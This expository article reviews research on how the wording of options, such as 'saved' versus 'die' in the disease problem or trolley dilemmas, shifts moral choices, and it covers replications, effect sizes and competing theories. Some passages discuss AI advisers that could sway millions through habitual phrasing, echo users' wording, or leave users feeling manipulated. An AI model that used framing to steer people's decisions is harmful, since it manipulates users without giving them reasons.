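# Framing effects on moral judgment and how AI advisers can exploit or reduce them

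## What framing effects are and how they are measured

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment or choice caused by how an option is described rather than by the option itself. Suppose a surgeon asks a woman whether her unconscious father should have an operation. The surgeon can tell her that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. Both sentences report the same facts. If she would consent after hearing the first but refuse after hearing the second, the wording has changed her decision. Psychologists have run experiments on such reversals since the early 1980s, and philosophers have used the results to ask how far people should trust their moral intuitions.

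An AI adviser is an AI system that describes options, gives reasons or recommends a choice to a person who decides. Most are chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in text. A surgeon chooses words for one family at a time, but an AI adviser may choose them for millions of people, so a habit of phrasing in one popular system could push all of them the same way. The user's wording can also affect the adviser's answer, because the user has to describe the situation first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that four models from 2024 and 2025 changed their verdicts on everyday dilemmas in 24.3% of cases when only the narrative point of view changed.

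*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, and 22% of users had felt manipulated by one. It is less clear how much of this use is moral advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, about 6% of which were requests for guidance on what to do in the user's own life. Ethics and spirituality were two of the nine topics, but health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of the requests. These categories probably understate the moral share, since a question about leaving a spouse counts as "relationships". In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by what the user wanted from the AI, including moral verdicts and decisions. Among the personal questions that 52 volunteers donated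 from their own chat histories, the share of such requests rose over time, and the volunteers underestimated how often they made them.

Some users also adopt the AI's description of their conduct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents real conversations in which people asked "am I doing the right thing", received a firm verdict and answered "you're right" or "I'll do it". Transcripts like these cannot establish that the wording changed what anybody did, so researchers need experiments to test that.

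### Kinds of frame

Druckman (2001) observed that "frame" and "framing" have no consistent definition across the many fields that use them. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which started the experimental work, used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of a choice. That conception depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. Many later researchers use "frame" to mean the wording itself, which is the part an experimenter can control.

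The most important distinction is between equivalence frames and emphasis frames. Equivalence frames describe the same facts in different ways, such as "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die". That pair is also an example of valence framing, which describes one outcome in positive or negative terms. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, points out that equivalence frames can differ in scale instead. For example, a politician can give the number of families who lose their homes each day or each year. Emphasis frames stress some considerations over others, so the two versions are not strictly equivalent. For instance, a speaker discussing government aid to the poor can stress that it is a humanitarian act or that it is an expense.

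Only equivalence frames give a clean test of inconsistency. The test relies on description invariance, a principle that Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, quotes from a later paper by Tversky and Kahneman: "Different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." Someone who favors aid more when it is described as a humanitarian act than as an expense has not broken this principle, because each description draws attention to a real reason. Kühberger reports a similar argument by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez about Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy can see killing his daughter as obedience to a goddess or as murder. Bermúdez holds that Agamemnon can rationally value the act differently under the two descriptions, even while knowing that they describe the same act. This argument is much harder to make for 90% survival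 and 10% mortality.

Changing one's mind between two logically equivalent wordings is hard to justify, though perhaps not impossible. Brugman notes that such wordings can still convey different information, because a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy hints that they favour it. A listener who takes the hint is responding to evidence about the speaker. Whether that justifies a change of mind depends on how much the speaker knows, and a chatbot's phrasing may not reflect a considered view.

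Most framing research does not compare logically equivalent descriptions of the same facts. Brugman cites a review of political communication experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames. These experiments show that people respond to what a speaker stresses, but they do not show that people contradict themselves.

Some framing experiments are not about morality, such as those that test whether shoppers prefer beef labelled "80% lean" to beef labelled "20% fat". *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) collects studies on moral questions and has useful criteria for choosing them. It leaves out medical decisions that people make only for themselves but keeps decisions made on behalf of someone else. It also leaves out experiments that change the facts, such as the number of workers a runaway trolley threatens, because people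 may have good reason to answer the two versions differently.

The best-known moral cases vary five different things:

| What varies | Two versions | Are the facts the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 200 of 600 people saved; 400 of 600 die | Yes |
| Vividness | One named child in need; a count of children in need | No, the name and story add detail |
| Label | "Collateral damage"; "dead civilians" | Roughly, though a label can blur a fact or carry a verdict |
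| Default (the option that takes effect if a person does nothing) | Organ donor unless you opt out; donor only if you opt in | Same options, but doing nothing has a different result |
| Starting number | A high or a low number shown before a judge sets a sentence | Yes, if the number is arbitrary |

The starting number differs from the other items on the list because it does not describe the options. It belongs there because an arbitrary number is no reason to change a criminal sentence, so any effect it has is as hard to defend as a different judgment when the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

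Valence framing takes several forms, and results for one do not carry over to the others. Attribute framing describes a single property in positive or negative terms, such as an operation's survival or mortality rate. Risky-choice framing offers a sure outcome and a gamble and describes both as gains or both as losses. The wording changes the reference point, the state against which people count an outcome as a gain or a loss. Goal framing contrasts the benefits of doing something with the drawbacks of not doing it. Kühberger regards attribute and risky-choice framing effects as robust but reports that meta-analyses have found very small and mostly non-significant effects for goal framing.

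### One wording each, or both

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one frame, chosen at random, and the experimenter compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both frames. Researchers on moral framing mostly use between-subjects designs, because people who see both versions may notice that they match and make their answers consistent. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues gathered, 86 had between-subjects designs and 19 had within-subjects ones. However, since each person in a between-subjects experiment sees only one frame, the experimenter never observes anyone changing their mind.

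When each person reads only one wording, the results show how much the wording shifts a group's choices, but not how many people it affects. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group a choice between a sure rescue and a gamble, worded as lives saved, and 72% took the sure option. In a second group, which read about deaths, 22% took it. This 50-point gap could mean that 50% of people would switch from the sure option to the gamble when "saved" becomes "die", while 22% would take the sure option and 28% would gamble under either wording. But the same results would appear if 72% switched in that direction, 22% switched in the opposite direction and only 6% made the same choice under both wordings. From these figures alone, the share of people whose choice depends on the wording could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. For a result of 55% against 45%, the possible range is 10% to 100%.

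Even specialists have drawn mistaken conclusions about individuals from group results. Kühberger writes that the roughly 75% of participants who chose the majority option in each group showed the framing effect and that the other 25% did not. But many of those who chose the sure rescue might also have chosen the sure option under the other wording, in which case the frame did not change their choice. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for concluding from the difference between groups that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change with the frame. Tversky and Kahneman were more careful when discussing a pair of money gambles, writing that their theory predicts a shift in group data and not a reversal in every individual.

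A within-subjects design shows which people change their answers between framings, but some people answer differently the second time even when the wording is the same. A good experiment therefore also repeats one wording to measure how often this happens.

### Measuring the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. If one group rates an act 4.6 out of 7 on average, the other rates it 4.0, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, then d is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For within-subjects studies, researchers usually divide by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating between frames instead, and McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of d directly.

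Many moral experiments produce percentages and not ratings. A common conversion is

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Converting an odds ratio to standard deviations assumes that each person has an underlying leaning toward the option and chooses it when the leaning passes some threshold. If leanings follow the bell-shaped logistic curve, their standard deviation is π/√3, about 1.81, on the log-odds scale, so multiplying the log of the odds ratio by √3/π, about 0.551, gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

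For 72% against 22%, the odds are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 and 0.22/0.78 = 0.282. The odds ratio is 9.12, its natural logarithm is 2.21, and d comes to about 1.2, well past the mark for "large". (Assuming a normal curve instead gives about 1.36, so second decimals deserve little respect.)

The formula can also convert d back to an odds ratio. McDonald and colleagues' pooled estimate for moral judgments, after a correction for missing studies, is d = 0.22. Dividing this by 0.551 gives a log odds ratio of 0.40, which is an odds ratio of 1.49. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, roughly 55% of people would choose an option under one wording and 45% under the other. The gap is smaller when opinion is lopsided. For example, the same d would raise support for an option from 5% to only about 7%.

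An effect of ten percentage points is much smaller than one of fifty, but it is still not trivial for an adviser with a large audience. If a million people faced an evenly balanced choice and the laboratory figure carried over, which is far from certain, the wording would change the number choosing each option by 100,000.

### Why published effects run large

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with strong results to be published more often than others. It distorts the literature most when effects are small and samples are modest. The effects that McDonald and colleagues collected came from about 178 participants each on average. Split between two frames, that is 89 per group, and a gap between groups of that size has to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 10 points, most studies will fail to detect it, and those that do will have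 results inflated by chance. If journals publish mainly those studies, a real effect will look larger in the literature than it is.

A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling averages out chance errors, but it cannot remove a bias that the published studies share. Analysts look for that bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak results suggests that some were never published. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical, then recalculates the estimate. McDonald and colleagues used it to lower their estimate from 0.50 to 0.22. The corrected figure is a rough guide, because small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer supervision of participants,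 and the method would then correct too much.

A preregistered replication repeats an earlier study with the hypotheses and analysis fixed publicly before the data are collected, so researchers cannot search afterwards for whichever comparison worked. Preregistration is now common well beyond framing research. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered surveys, of 695 Americans in total, that asked how often people sought moral advice from a chatbot. Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second.

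When a corrected meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication disagree about the same scenario, the replication usually deserves more weight because its result does not depend on guesses about missing results. Its scope is limited, however, because it tests one scenario, with one wording, on the people who happened to take part.

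## The disease problem and the wording of lives saved or lost

Researchers have studied the disease problem more than any other framing task. Tversky and Kahneman put it to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in short classroom questionnaires. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, with an expected death toll of 600, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. The questionnaire told them to treat the scientific estimates of each program's results as exact. One group read about lives saved and the other about lives lost:

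| Wording | Sure program | Risky program | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programs, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average. Neither choice is an error, since one person may prefer to save 200 people for certain and another may prefer a chance of saving everybody. Both attitudes are consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic model of rational choice under risk. But preferring certainty when the outcome is described as "200 saved" and the gamble when the same outcome is described as "400 die" violates the theory. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among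 university faculty and physicians.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people evaluate changes from a reference point rather than final outcomes, such as the number of people alive at the end, and wording can move that point. "Will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths, so that 200 survivors are a gain, while "will die" encourages them to start from everyone being alive, so that 400 deaths are a loss. Kühberger points out that the situation itself contains no gains, because the disease can only take lives.

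The theory then says that each additional life saved or lost has less effect on subjective value than the one before. For gains, the value curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so saving 200 people seems more than a third as good as saving 600. For losses, the curve is convex and its fall also slows, so 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion.

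In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman gave the curve a formula, with typical values that they estimated from choices between money gambles:

- for a gain of x, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss of x, v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

In the "saved" wording, the sure program is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving all 600 people is worth 600^0.88, or about 278, so a one-in-three chance of that is worth about 93, less than the sure program. In the "die" wording, the sure program is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. Losing all 600 is worth about −627, so a two-in-three chance of that is worth about −418, which makes the gamble the less bad option.

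The reversal in this calculation comes from the bend in the value curve. If the exponent were 1, the two programs would tie under either wording. Explanations of framing often cite loss aversion, but the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the "die" wording, so it doesn't change which one scores higher. Without it, the gamble would still be preferred, at −186 compared with −195 for the sure option.

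The formula also does not predict how many people will choose each program. It values the sure rescue about 14% above the gamble and rates the sure deaths only about 5% worse than the gamble, yet the share of students who chose the gamble under the "die" wording was slightly larger than the share who chose the sure program under the "saved" wording. Kühberger notes that prospect theory has no error model, meaning it does not explain how a difference in value determines the proportion of people who choose each option.

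The calculation above uses the stated probabilities, but in the full theory people replace these with decision weights, which understate moderate and high probabilities. This makes the sure rescue more attractive and the sure deaths more repellent. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of certainty with another epidemic problem. Most people disliked a sure loss of 75 lives more than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble's expected loss is 80. Between a 10% chance of losing 75 and an 8% chance of losing 100, most preferred the 10% chance of losing 75.

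Tversky and Kahneman then described those smaller risks in two steps. There was a 10% probability that a particular virus carried the disease, and people would die only if it did. In that case, one program meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall risks were still 10% and 8%, but people chose as they had when the loss of 75 was certain. An official who describes the options this way could lead most people to pick the program with the higher expected death toll without stating anything false.

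### Fuzzy-trace theory and the missing zeros

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, explains the reversal without a value curve. According to the theory, people choose using the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, and turn to exact numbers only when the gist doesn't distinguish them. In the "saved" wording, the sure program becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some people are saved or nobody is". The only difference is the possibility of saving nobody, so people choose the sure program. In the "die" wording, they compare "some people die" with "some people die or nobody does", and the gamble looks better because it's possible that nobody dies.

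Both theories predict the original result, but their predictions differ when the experimenter deletes the gamble's zero outcome ("nobody is saved" or "nobody dies"). Prospect theory assigns this outcome a value of zero, so deleting it should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, the contrast between the options comes entirely from the zero outcome. Without it, both options reduce to "some people are saved" in one frame and "some people die" in the other, so the framing effect should disappear.

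Kühberger and Carmen Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people in the United States and Europe, using environmental problems that threatened people, fish or forests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated it as a preregistered replication with 1,119 people in China. The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble:

| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner: "saved" / "lost" | Zhou and colleagues: "saved" / "lost" |
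|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes stated | 30% / 61% | 44% / 65% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% / 48% | 57% / 54% |
| Only the zero outcome stated | 23% / 78% | 31% / 76% |

Deleting the zero outcome removed the effect in both experiments, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. This is not decisive evidence for the theory, because the deletion also makes the gamble ambiguous. People who read only of a one-in-three chance that everyone is saved may assume that some will survive otherwise, which makes the gamble more attractive. People who read only of a two-in-three chance that everyone dies may assume that some will die otherwise, which makes it less attractive. Both assumptions would reduce the framing effect, so ambiguity could also explain the results. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to make sure people know that the missing outcome is zero even though the option does not mention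 it.

Kühberger's own explanation is that the sure program is described incompletely. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble states both outcomes. The sure program therefore sounds purely good in one wording and purely bad in the other, while the gamble sounds mixed in both. When Kühberger and others added the missing half ("and 400 people will not be saved"), the framing effect disappeared. When people in another of his experiments evaluated each program separately, the wording changed their opinion of the sure program but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble.

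Zhou and colleagues also varied how many lives were at stake. In one experiment, about 900 people chose between two treatments for a group of children made ill by contaminated water. One treatment would certainly save the health of 10 children, and the other was a gamble with a 25% chance of saving them all. The gamble would save 8 children on average if 32 were sick, and 12 if 48 were. Under the "saved" wording, raising the number of sick children from 32 to 48 increased the share choosing the gamble only from 44% to 50%. Changing the wording to "damaged" in the 32-child case increased that share from 44% to 70%.

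### How well the result has held up

The largest coordinated replication is the Many Labs project, in which dozens of research teams ran identical experiments. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported results for the disease problem from 6,271 people in 36 samples. They dropped the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease and replaced the United States with the participants' own country. The effect was d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), and they calculated the original effect as 1.13. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, an effect of 0.60 means that about 63% choose the sure program under one wording and 37% under the other. That is a gap of about 27 points, compared with 50 in the original study.

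The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and never significantly reversed. It varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and was about the same online and in laboratories, and inside and outside the United States. The original figure probably overstates the general effect. Tversky and Kahneman called their problems "selected illustrations", and researchers who pick striking examples tend to pick some in which chance has enlarged the effect. Still, 0.60 is nearly three times 0.22, the corrected estimate for moral judgments in general from a meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues.

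Other evidence points to an effect of similar size. Kühberger describes a 2022 project that varied the probabilities, the layout, the size of the stakes and what was at risk (human lives, animals, crops or money), and found an average gap of about 26 points. He and a colleague had also pooled the published studies and estimated d = 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, which, unusually, raised the figure.

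In a within-subjects study, *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) analysed choices by 43 students who each faced hundreds of short disease problems, with "saved" and "die" versions mixed together. The students chose the gamble in 39.9% of "saved" trials and 60.1% of "die" trials. They had only one or three seconds for each choice, which left little time to notice that two problems matched, so people with more time to compare the two wordings may be more consistent.

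The COVID-19 pandemic made the scenario much less hypothetical. Otterbring and colleagues (2021), in *Replication and extension of framing effects to compliance with health behaviors*, found the framing effect in two experiments, whether the disease was real or invented, although people took fewer risks overall when it was real. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020. The effect was somewhat larger than in Many Labs, and larger still among people who reported more stress or more concern about the virus. How susceptible people were to the wording was unrelated to how closely they said they followed safety rules, so the result only weakly supports the idea that "lives saved" messages would change behaviour in an epidemic.

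One pandemic replication had a different result. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020 to imagine being in charge of their state's COVID-19 policy. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They could choose between two ways of loosening the rules, one that would save 200 of those people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. According to the *Appendix to Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025), 59% chose the sure option when the question mentioned lives saved, 54% when it mentioned deaths and 64% when it mentioned both.

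The gap of about 5 points was not statistically significant. The uncertainty around it runs from about −3 to 13 points, which excludes the 27-point gap implied by Many Labs, so a small sample cannot explain the difference. (Gaines slightly overstates the Many Labs effect by reading its interval as 53% to 67% of the original effect. Those figures are values of d, and 0.60 is 53% of 1.13.)

The new setting may matter more than the new wording. Gaines had changed the "saved" wording to "200 of those 600 people", which brings the remaining 400 to mind and might be expected to shrink the effect. But the results differed most from 1981 under the "die" wording, which was close to the original. There, 54% chose the sure option, compared with 22% in 1981. The original programs fight a disease, whereas in this version the respondent permits deaths by relaxing rules that many Americans had strong opinions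 about, and it is less obvious which outcome counts as the reference point.

Gaines's data suggest that people still respond to wording when the stakes feel real. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, and about 14 points among those losing sleep over the pandemic. Neither figure was statistically significant, but both fit the link between worry and framing that Rachev and colleagues found in their much larger sample. Gaines also compared the result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, though none was as large as the original.

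### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection, accepting the data but denying that people are inconsistent. He argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", just as someone who says "I have 20 dollars" may have 25. On the same reading, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will. If he is right, the sure program is better in the first wording than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first.

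Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program when it was described as 200 lives saved and 26% when it was described as 400 lives lost. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16. But with only about 38 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

In *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported repeating the experiment with about 98 people in each group. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In the latest two runs, with 250 students in all, 63% chose the sure option when it was worded as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 die. Mandel disputed parts of the replication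 in a reply on his website. The replication and classroom results make it unlikely that most of the effect comes from readers taking "200" as a minimum, though some may well read it that way.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Kühberger summarises Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's broader defence of people who respond to frames. They argue that a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can hint at what the speaker expected or prefers. People tend to describe something by the property that is higher than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full has probably seen it emptier, and someone who reports that 200 people will be saved probably regards 200 as a good result.

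The strength of the hint depends on how closely the speaker's choice of words matches her opinion. Suppose a health official says "saved" 80% of the time when she favours the sure program and 40% of the time when she does not. A listener who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she favours it should raise that estimate to 67% on hearing "saved" (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). If her department's style guide requires "saved" in every case, the estimate should stay at 50%.

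Information leakage explains everyday cases well, such as the glass, but probably not the whole of the disease problem. In Wyszynski and Diederich's experiment, the same source used both wordings repeatedly, so neither could signal a preference. The students still chose the gamble 20 percentage points more often when the problem mentioned deaths, though they may have been following a habit that serves them well in conversation. Kühberger also describes an experiment without language. Researchers trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds' willingness to gamble depended on whether four pellets was more or less than they were used to, much as prospect theory would predict.

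Experts who learn that their own choices reversed do not seem to defend the reversal as a sensible response to the wording. Gaines quotes Kahneman recalling that Tversky found the effect among public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when told.

The leakage argument is strongest when the speaker is an adviser. People consult a doctor partly because the doctor knows more than they do, and a doctor who says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" may be conveying a judgment that the operation is worth having. But the patient gets that judgment without the doctor's reasons and may not notice it. If the doctor has already recommended the operation outright, the wording adds no information about the doctor's view and should not sway the patient further.

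Both wordings of the disease problem give the exact numbers, so an adviser's hint cannot improve anyone's estimate of how many people will live. It can only suggest whether the adviser would gamble with the lives of 600 people for a chance of saving them all. It makes sense to defer to an expert on a survival rate, but it is much less clear why a person should defer to the same expert on how much risk to accept with other people's lives, especially without hearing an argument for it.

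The hint is weaker when the adviser is a chatbot, which may write "saved" because similar texts usually do, because its developer prefers a reassuring tone, or because the user used the word first. If a hospital administrator asks how many patients a policy would save and the chatbot answers in the same terms, the administrator may take the repeated wording as support for the policy.

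## Trolley dilemmas worded as saving or killing

In the disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, so their answers depend partly on how they feel about risk. The trolley dilemma contains no gamble, so if wording changes people's answers to it, attitudes to risk cannot be the reason. A runaway trolley is heading toward five people on a track, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced cases of this kind in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's later versions made them famous.

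### Changes of fact and changes of wording

Most trolley experiments change the facts of the story. In the "push" version, as Lombrozo (2009) describes it, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. This still sacrifices one person to save five, but many people who would throw the switch would not push the man. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the difference in means justifies judging the two cases differently. Even if it doesn't, the two stories describe different acts, so a person who judges them differently has not been swayed by wording.

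In a wording experiment, all participants read about the same switch, but some read that throwing it will save five people and others that it will kill one.

Changing who acts is a borderline case of framing. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, cites an experiment in which 90% of people said "John" could permissibly throw the switch, but only 65% said so when the person at the switch was "you". Some researchers count this as framing. Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but none of this about John. If she is right, the two versions differ in their facts as well as their wording.

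### The "save" and "kill" wordings

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people hypothetical dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. According to McDonald and colleagues, more people agreed to act in the trolley problem when they read the "save" version. A second study in the same paper tested a different effect by varying the order and context of the dilemmas.

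The two researchers had already tested such wordings in 1993 with a colleague, Jorgensen. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of this literature, quotes the texts, which described the options roughly as follows:

| Option | "Kill" wording | "Save" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Results in the death of the one person on the side track | Results in the five people on the main track being saved |
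| Do nothing | Results in the death of the five | Results in the one person being saved |

The 1993 experiment found an effect of wording in two separate samples, one of 361 people and one of 60. The review calls the effects "quite large" but adds that framing effects in other fields have disappeared when researchers described the problems more fully.

In the disease problem, "200 saved" and "400 die" can each be worked out from the other, given the total of 600. In the trolley problem, however, "five saved" and "one dead" are facts about different people, and neither implies the other. The two trolley wordings are equivalent only because the story tells every reader what will happen to all six people. Demaree-Cotton stresses that all the participants knew that throwing the switch would leave five alive and one dead.

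Prospect theory does not predict a reversal here. Saving five people is a larger gain than saving one, and losing one is a smaller loss than losing five, so throwing the switch is the better option under either wording. The trolley results fit better with Kühberger's explanation of the disease problem, that a one-sided description makes an option sound purely good or purely bad. "Throw the switch and one person dies" leaves out the five survivors, and readers deciding whether to agree with it may give them too little weight. But "do nothing and five people die" is just as one-sided, so this explanation works best if people judge each sentence separately instead of comparing the two.

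People in the 1993 experiment rated their agreement on a scale, which makes the result harder to interpret. The average can rise without anyone changing sides, for example if people who slightly agreed with throwing the switch now strongly agree. Someone might also agree more with both options in the "save" wording, because saving people sounds good, and still prefer the same one.

Another limitation is that the 1996 study asked people to choose a course of action and did not ask whether the action was morally right. Demaree-Cotton left the study out of her analysis for this reason. A person can believe that throwing the switch is right and still say that she would not do it. The study is therefore better evidence that wording affects what people say they would do than that it affects their moral judgments.

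### Later experiments disagree

Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, randomly assigned 591 undergraduates to 12 groups. The groups differed in the dilemma (the switch or the footbridge, also called the push case), the wording (positive, neutral or negative) and the number of workers in danger (5 or 15). All three significantly affected people's decisions, but only the effect of the wording is a framing effect. The three factors also interacted, so the effect of the wording varied between versions of the story. Each group had only about 49 people, too few to measure the effect in any one version precisely.

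*Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports almost no framing effect in a larger experiment, which tested the classic trolley dilemma on 1,040 people and was designed to fix methodological problems in earlier studies. Choices did not differ significantly between the two frames. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size, confirmed that the effect was very small. An unplanned analysis suggested that the wording might matter more for some parts of the description than for others, but this result weakened when the researchers varied their methods.

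The size of this experiment makes the result hard to dismiss. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, an experiment with 520 people per frame would detect a ten-percentage-point shift caused by wording about nine times in ten. McDonald and colleagues' corrected average for moral judgments implies a shift of about that size.

McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis also suggests that wording has less effect outside the disease problem. Before correction for publication bias, the average effect was d = 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios. But 91 of the 127 results from those other scenarios came from modified versions of the disease problem, which averaged 0.53. The remaining 36 or so would have to average roughly 0.3 for the overall average to be 0.46. This estimate is crude because it ignores the studies' weights in the meta-analysis. Not all of the remaining scenarios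 involved trolleys, and correcting for publication bias would probably lower the estimate.

The evidence that wording changes decisions is much weaker for the trolley problem than for the disease problem, where dozens of laboratories have found a substantial effect. Wording may have mattered more in the 1990s, when few participants had heard of the trolley problem, than it does now, when many people have already decided on their answer.

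### The same people under both wordings

The group comparisons above don't show what share of individuals would change their minds. Demaree-Cotton estimated that share at about 20% on average, the figure that McDonald and colleagues criticised, but she based it on differences between groups, which give only a minimum. None of the experiments she averaged compared "save" with "kill".

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people for four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable. The limit to "some" judgments matters because a within-subjects design can show that one type changes with the frame while another does not. They also wrote that all earlier work on moral framing had compared separate groups. That seems too strong, since in the same year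 McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, counted 19 articles with within-subjects designs. The average effect in those studies was clearly above zero, so letting people see both versions does not remove it.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested how stable such answers are when the wording stays the same. Participants judged the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between sessions. A within-subjects framing study needs this kind of data as a baseline. If, for instance, 25% of people changed their verdict when the wording changed and 15% did so when it stayed the same, only the extra 10 points would be evidence of framing.

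*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports how often people contradict themselves and what they do about it. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later judged them again. In the first round, people answered the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. That figure overstates their inconsistency because it includes one-point differences. The average difference across all pairs was about one point out of a possible five, and some of that would probably appear even if people answered the same question twice.

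On the second attempt, people fully resolved 46% of the mismatches. Some of this improvement could be chance, since people who answered inconsistently by accident may well answer consistently the next time, so the comparison between groups is more informative. People who saw the cases one at a time again reduced their total inconsistency by 23% on average, while people who saw each pair together on one screen reduced it by 38%. Also showing people their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent brought the reduction to 48%, but the extra gain was not statistically significant. Some participants admitted an inconsistency but left it unresolved.

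### Whether philosophical training protects

Professional philosophers might be expected to do better, because they are used to comparing cases and many know the framing literature. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They tested the effect of "saved" and "die" on two risky choices rather than on trolley cases. One choice involved a disease expected to kill 800 people and the other a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600.

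Each person answered one problem in each wording. The table uses only the first answer, which an earlier answer could not have influenced:

| Group | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The odds ratios convert to about d = 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for other academics, well above the 0.60 that the Many Labs project found in a broader population. The difference between the two groups was not significant. Its margin of error is compatible with philosophers being slightly less susceptible than other academics, by at most a little under 0.2 in d.

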